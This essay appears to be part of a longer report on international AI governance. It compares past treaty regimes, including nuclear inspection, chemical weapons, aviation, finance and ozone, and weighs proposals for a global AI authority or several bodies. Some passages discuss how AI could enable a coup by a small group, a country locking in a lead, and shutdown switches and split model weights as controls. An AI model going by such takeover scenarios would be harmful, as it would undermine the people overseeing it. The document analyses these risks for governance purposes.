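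Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. In those five areas, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Effects also tended to be smaller for treaties negotiated in larger forums, though Poirier and Hoffman call this pattern only suggestive.

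At face value, this is discouraging for the Paris Call, which relies mainly on reporting and publication, and for a framework negotiated among all UN members. It favours a small group that can impose penalties, preferably through trade. Among the proposals for AI, jurisdictional certification is the closest to that.

But the findings apply only partly to AI. The review covered 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and it could include only those whose effects somebody had measured. "No measurable effect" may mean that a treaty failed or that the studies were too weak to tell. Governments probably accept penalties most readily for rules they already intend to follow, so some treaties with penalties might have worked without them. The review also excluded agreements between two countries, so it is no guide to a deal between the United States and China.

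Overseeing AI also means persuading unusually few people. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the review, including an association with more child labour. But to end child labour, a government has to change the behaviour of huge numbers of employers and families, while a limit on frontier training would apply to a handful of companies.

### Five earlier regimes

Averages hide a good deal, so it helps to look at the institutions that people most often propose as models for AI.

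The record of nuclear inspection is mixed. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled in 1957 for a much weaker agency, which for decades mostly checked the material that states declared. Iraq had joined the non-proliferation treaty and accepted inspections, but it still ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site inspectors had been visiting. They uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In response, stronger powers introduced in 1997 let inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, but only in states that agree to this separately.

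In Iran's case, nuclear inspectors did their job, but the governments that had to act on their findings could not keep to one policy. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that Iranian whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s. The IAEA confirmed the violation and reported it to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. Iran eventually accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief, under a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew two years later, after a change of president. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

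An AI inspectorate would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited in nuclear inspections, because checking a declared data centre is far easier than finding a hidden one. AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, because the number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant.

Chemical weapons inspectors have more power on paper, because members can demand short-notice inspections. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up its declared stockpile, but its forces went on using chemical weapons. The other members suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's veto in the Security Council blocked stronger action, as Wasil explains. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syria's new rulers promised to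 help inspectors find what was left.

The Chemical Weapons Convention resembles a possible AI treaty in that private companies, for ordinary commercial reasons, make much of what inspectors have to monitor. But most armies had little use for chemical weapons by the time their governments banned them, whereas the US and Chinese governments both consider frontier AI essential.

Aviation has a better record. ICAO, which sets the safety standards, has audited how states oversee their airlines since 1999, and other governments decide whether to act on the results. When auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States later did the same. Thailand set up a new regulator, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. Jurisdictional certification would copy this arrangement for AI. But an airline has to land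 in a country to serve it, while people can use a foreign AI model over the internet.

Finance works similarly without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks then check customers from those countries more closely, and most governments change their laws to get off the list. The United Arab Emirates did so between 2022 and 2024. Chip sellers and cloud companies could screen customers much as banks do. But a listed country usually has a lot of foreign business to lose, while China has less to lose because it already can't buy the best American chips.

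The task force is also more lenient with powerful countries when it compiles its financial lists. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States their lowest grade for keeping track of who owns its companies, but the task force never listed it. In both aviation and finance, one organisation sets the standard, and many governments and companies punish those who fall short. This arrangement has worked well against mid-sized states, but nobody has shown that it works against the largest.

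The ozone treaty is the most encouraging case. In 1985, governments signed a convention that set no limits. Two years later, two dozen countries and the European Community agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century. They restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer members switch. The parties could also tighten limits on chemicals already covered by the protocol without needing every parliament to ratify the change. Every UN member eventually joined, and the protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article from Earth.Org.

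That rule for tightening limits would be valuable for AI, where a threshold may go out of date within a year. The industries are also alike, since a few companies made most of the chemicals. But those companies could develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers, whereas a developer that gives up frontier AI has no harmless product that would earn it as much.

### Concentrated power

An authority that could do what the nuclear agency couldn't would also be worth capturing, because whoever controlled it could block a rival country's companies or learn their secrets. It could also be wrong, and then every member would make the same mistake.

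A calculation with invented numbers shows that this last danger depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that each regulator has a 10% chance of misjudging a new system, and that a developer turned down by one regulator can go to another. If the system is useful and harmless, a single global regulator wrongly blocks it one time in ten, while five independent regulators all block it only one time in 100,000. If the system could cause a global disaster, the single regulator wrongly approves it one time in ten, while at least one of the five does so 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Having several regulators therefore lowers the risk of blocking useful systems but raises the risk of a disaster that any single approval could cause.

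Power can become concentrated even without a central authority. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the firm's next AI system before anyone outside has seen it. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group might be enough. Most public rules would not cover such early access because they begin to apply when a company releases a model.

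A whole country could pull ahead in the same way. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a small lead can become a large one if growth keeps speeding up. Suppose two countries follow the same path a year apart. If output doubles every year, the leader always has twice as much as the follower. But if the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, the leader has grown eightfold after 21 months, while the follower, nine months in, hasn't finished its first doubling. The leader is then more than four times as large and could use that advantage to shut the follower out for good. Nobody knows whether AI will cause growth like that.

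*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentration should explain why the usual means of correction would fail. That is a useful test for both sides. People who fear a corporate coup have to explain how a company's leaders would get past the courts, a government and competitors. A global authority would have no competitor and probably no court above it, and its members' main remedy would be to leave. But a regulator with no models of its own would be poorly placed to stage a coup.

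Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any job that people can. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging them would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This argument has much less force against an inspectorate, which would regulate AI rather than build it.

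#### Votes, switches and expiry dates

Another Forethought paper, *An international project to develop AGI*, instead tentatively supports a project led by the United States and eight other founding countries. Members would need the project's approval for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside it. The paper describes the details as rough and probably wrong in places, but they are specific enough to test.

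The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or how to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and the other founders would together hold 67%, just over that threshold.

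The proposal's summary adds that two-thirds of the founders must also agree, so any four of the nine could block a major decision, however few shares they held. The draft treaty omits this rule. Without it, the United States could end up able to take even major decisions alone, because companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those votes lapsed, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, which would be enough for a major decision.

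Physical safeguards might hold up better than voting rules. Under the proposal, every founder's leaders would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would keep one part of the encrypted model, so that no country could take it and run it alone. But somebody has to combine the parts to use the model, and whoever controls the computers then could misuse it. The switches would also let any one founder halt the project to get its way. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept them, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be free to destroy them. The treaty would also forbid the project from building an AI that is loyal to one country or person, which is a sensible rule if testers can detect violations.

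The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms by 2045 or within five years of building AGI, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives a reason to doubt that this time limit would help. If progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI would decide what happened next worldwide, including whether to give any power back, so an expiry date five years later would come too late. Expiry dates suit a regulator better, despite the risk that one government blocks renewal, because a regulator would have no superhuman system to keep itself in power after its mandate ended.

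### Several bodies, at their best and in 2026

The case for several institutions rests on their advantages as well as on fear of a single one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people manage shared water and fisheries. She found that governments, private users and civil groups could govern a resource together with nobody in overall charge. The paper argues that such a network may suit AI better than a hierarchy because the technology and its uses change so quickly.

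At its best, a regime complex for AI would divide the work. The UN's scientific panel would assess the evidence, the network of institutes would write the tests, the United States and China would warn each other of accidents, and regional pools would supply computing power. Countries could try different rules and copy what worked. If one institution failed, the others would continue, whereas the failure of a single central body could discredit the whole effort. Some of this already happens outside the great powers. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) describes regional forums, representing 62% of the world economy, that pursue shared safety aims in ways that suit local needs.

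Ostrom's cases differ from frontier AI in important ways, though. People who share a fishery can usually see each other's boats, and they go hungry if the fish run out. An AI company can't see what its rivals are training, and much of the harm from AI may fall on people elsewhere.

The existing institutions are also far from dividing the work among themselves. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes them as new and partly overlapping. An earlier study of more than a hundred of them, by Geith and his colleagues, found that they were concentrated in Europe and that their functions differed only slightly. If many organisations do roughly the same job, the system has the expense of several bodies without much of the benefit.

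The bodies also split along political lines. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI institutions and agreements by adding up the weight each gives to sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting the weight it gives to rights and safety. Bodies that admit members by shared values scored below zero, and those open to every state scored zero or above. The EU's AI Act scored −2 and the Chinese-led organisation +2. Part of the pattern comes from the formula, which adds three items and subtracts only two. A body that gave full weight to all five would score +1, which is UNESCO's score. But the split matches events in 2026, when many of the states that wanted access joined one organisation and most of those that wanted testing signed other texts.

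A more basic objection is that a regime complex suits only ordinary AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that states develop strategic AI in rival blocs, such as NATO and the Chinese military, and that better institutional design would not bring these blocs together. The incident channel between the United States and China is slight evidence against this, since it deals with the most advanced systems and links rival blocs.

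Chesterman thinks neither kind of design accounts enough for the companies' power. Governments can tax them, cut off their supply of chips or close markets to them, but a few firms decide what to build, how fast and with what precautions. Government power is also less steady than it looks. In January 2025 the United States adopted controls on exporting the weights of some advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce them. A global authority would depend on the same governments and so have the same problem, though it could at least ask all the companies the same questions.

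Cihon and colleagues suggested judging whether a scattered system is good enough by watching whether its parts contradict each other, whether they cooperate, and whether new efforts fill the gaps. By late 2026 there were few open contradictions, though two sets of technical standards could still emerge, and there was some cooperation on testing. The gaps were the worst part, because no international institution was responsible for deciding whether a frontier model was too dangerous to train or release. The only proposed negotiation that might create one was over the framework Guterres had asked for in Bridgetown. Chesterman argues that governments make changes of that size only after a crisis, as they did after both world wars. The break-ins of 2026 were serious enough to bring company heads before the Security Council, but so far they have led only to appeals, pledges and a promised telephone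 line.
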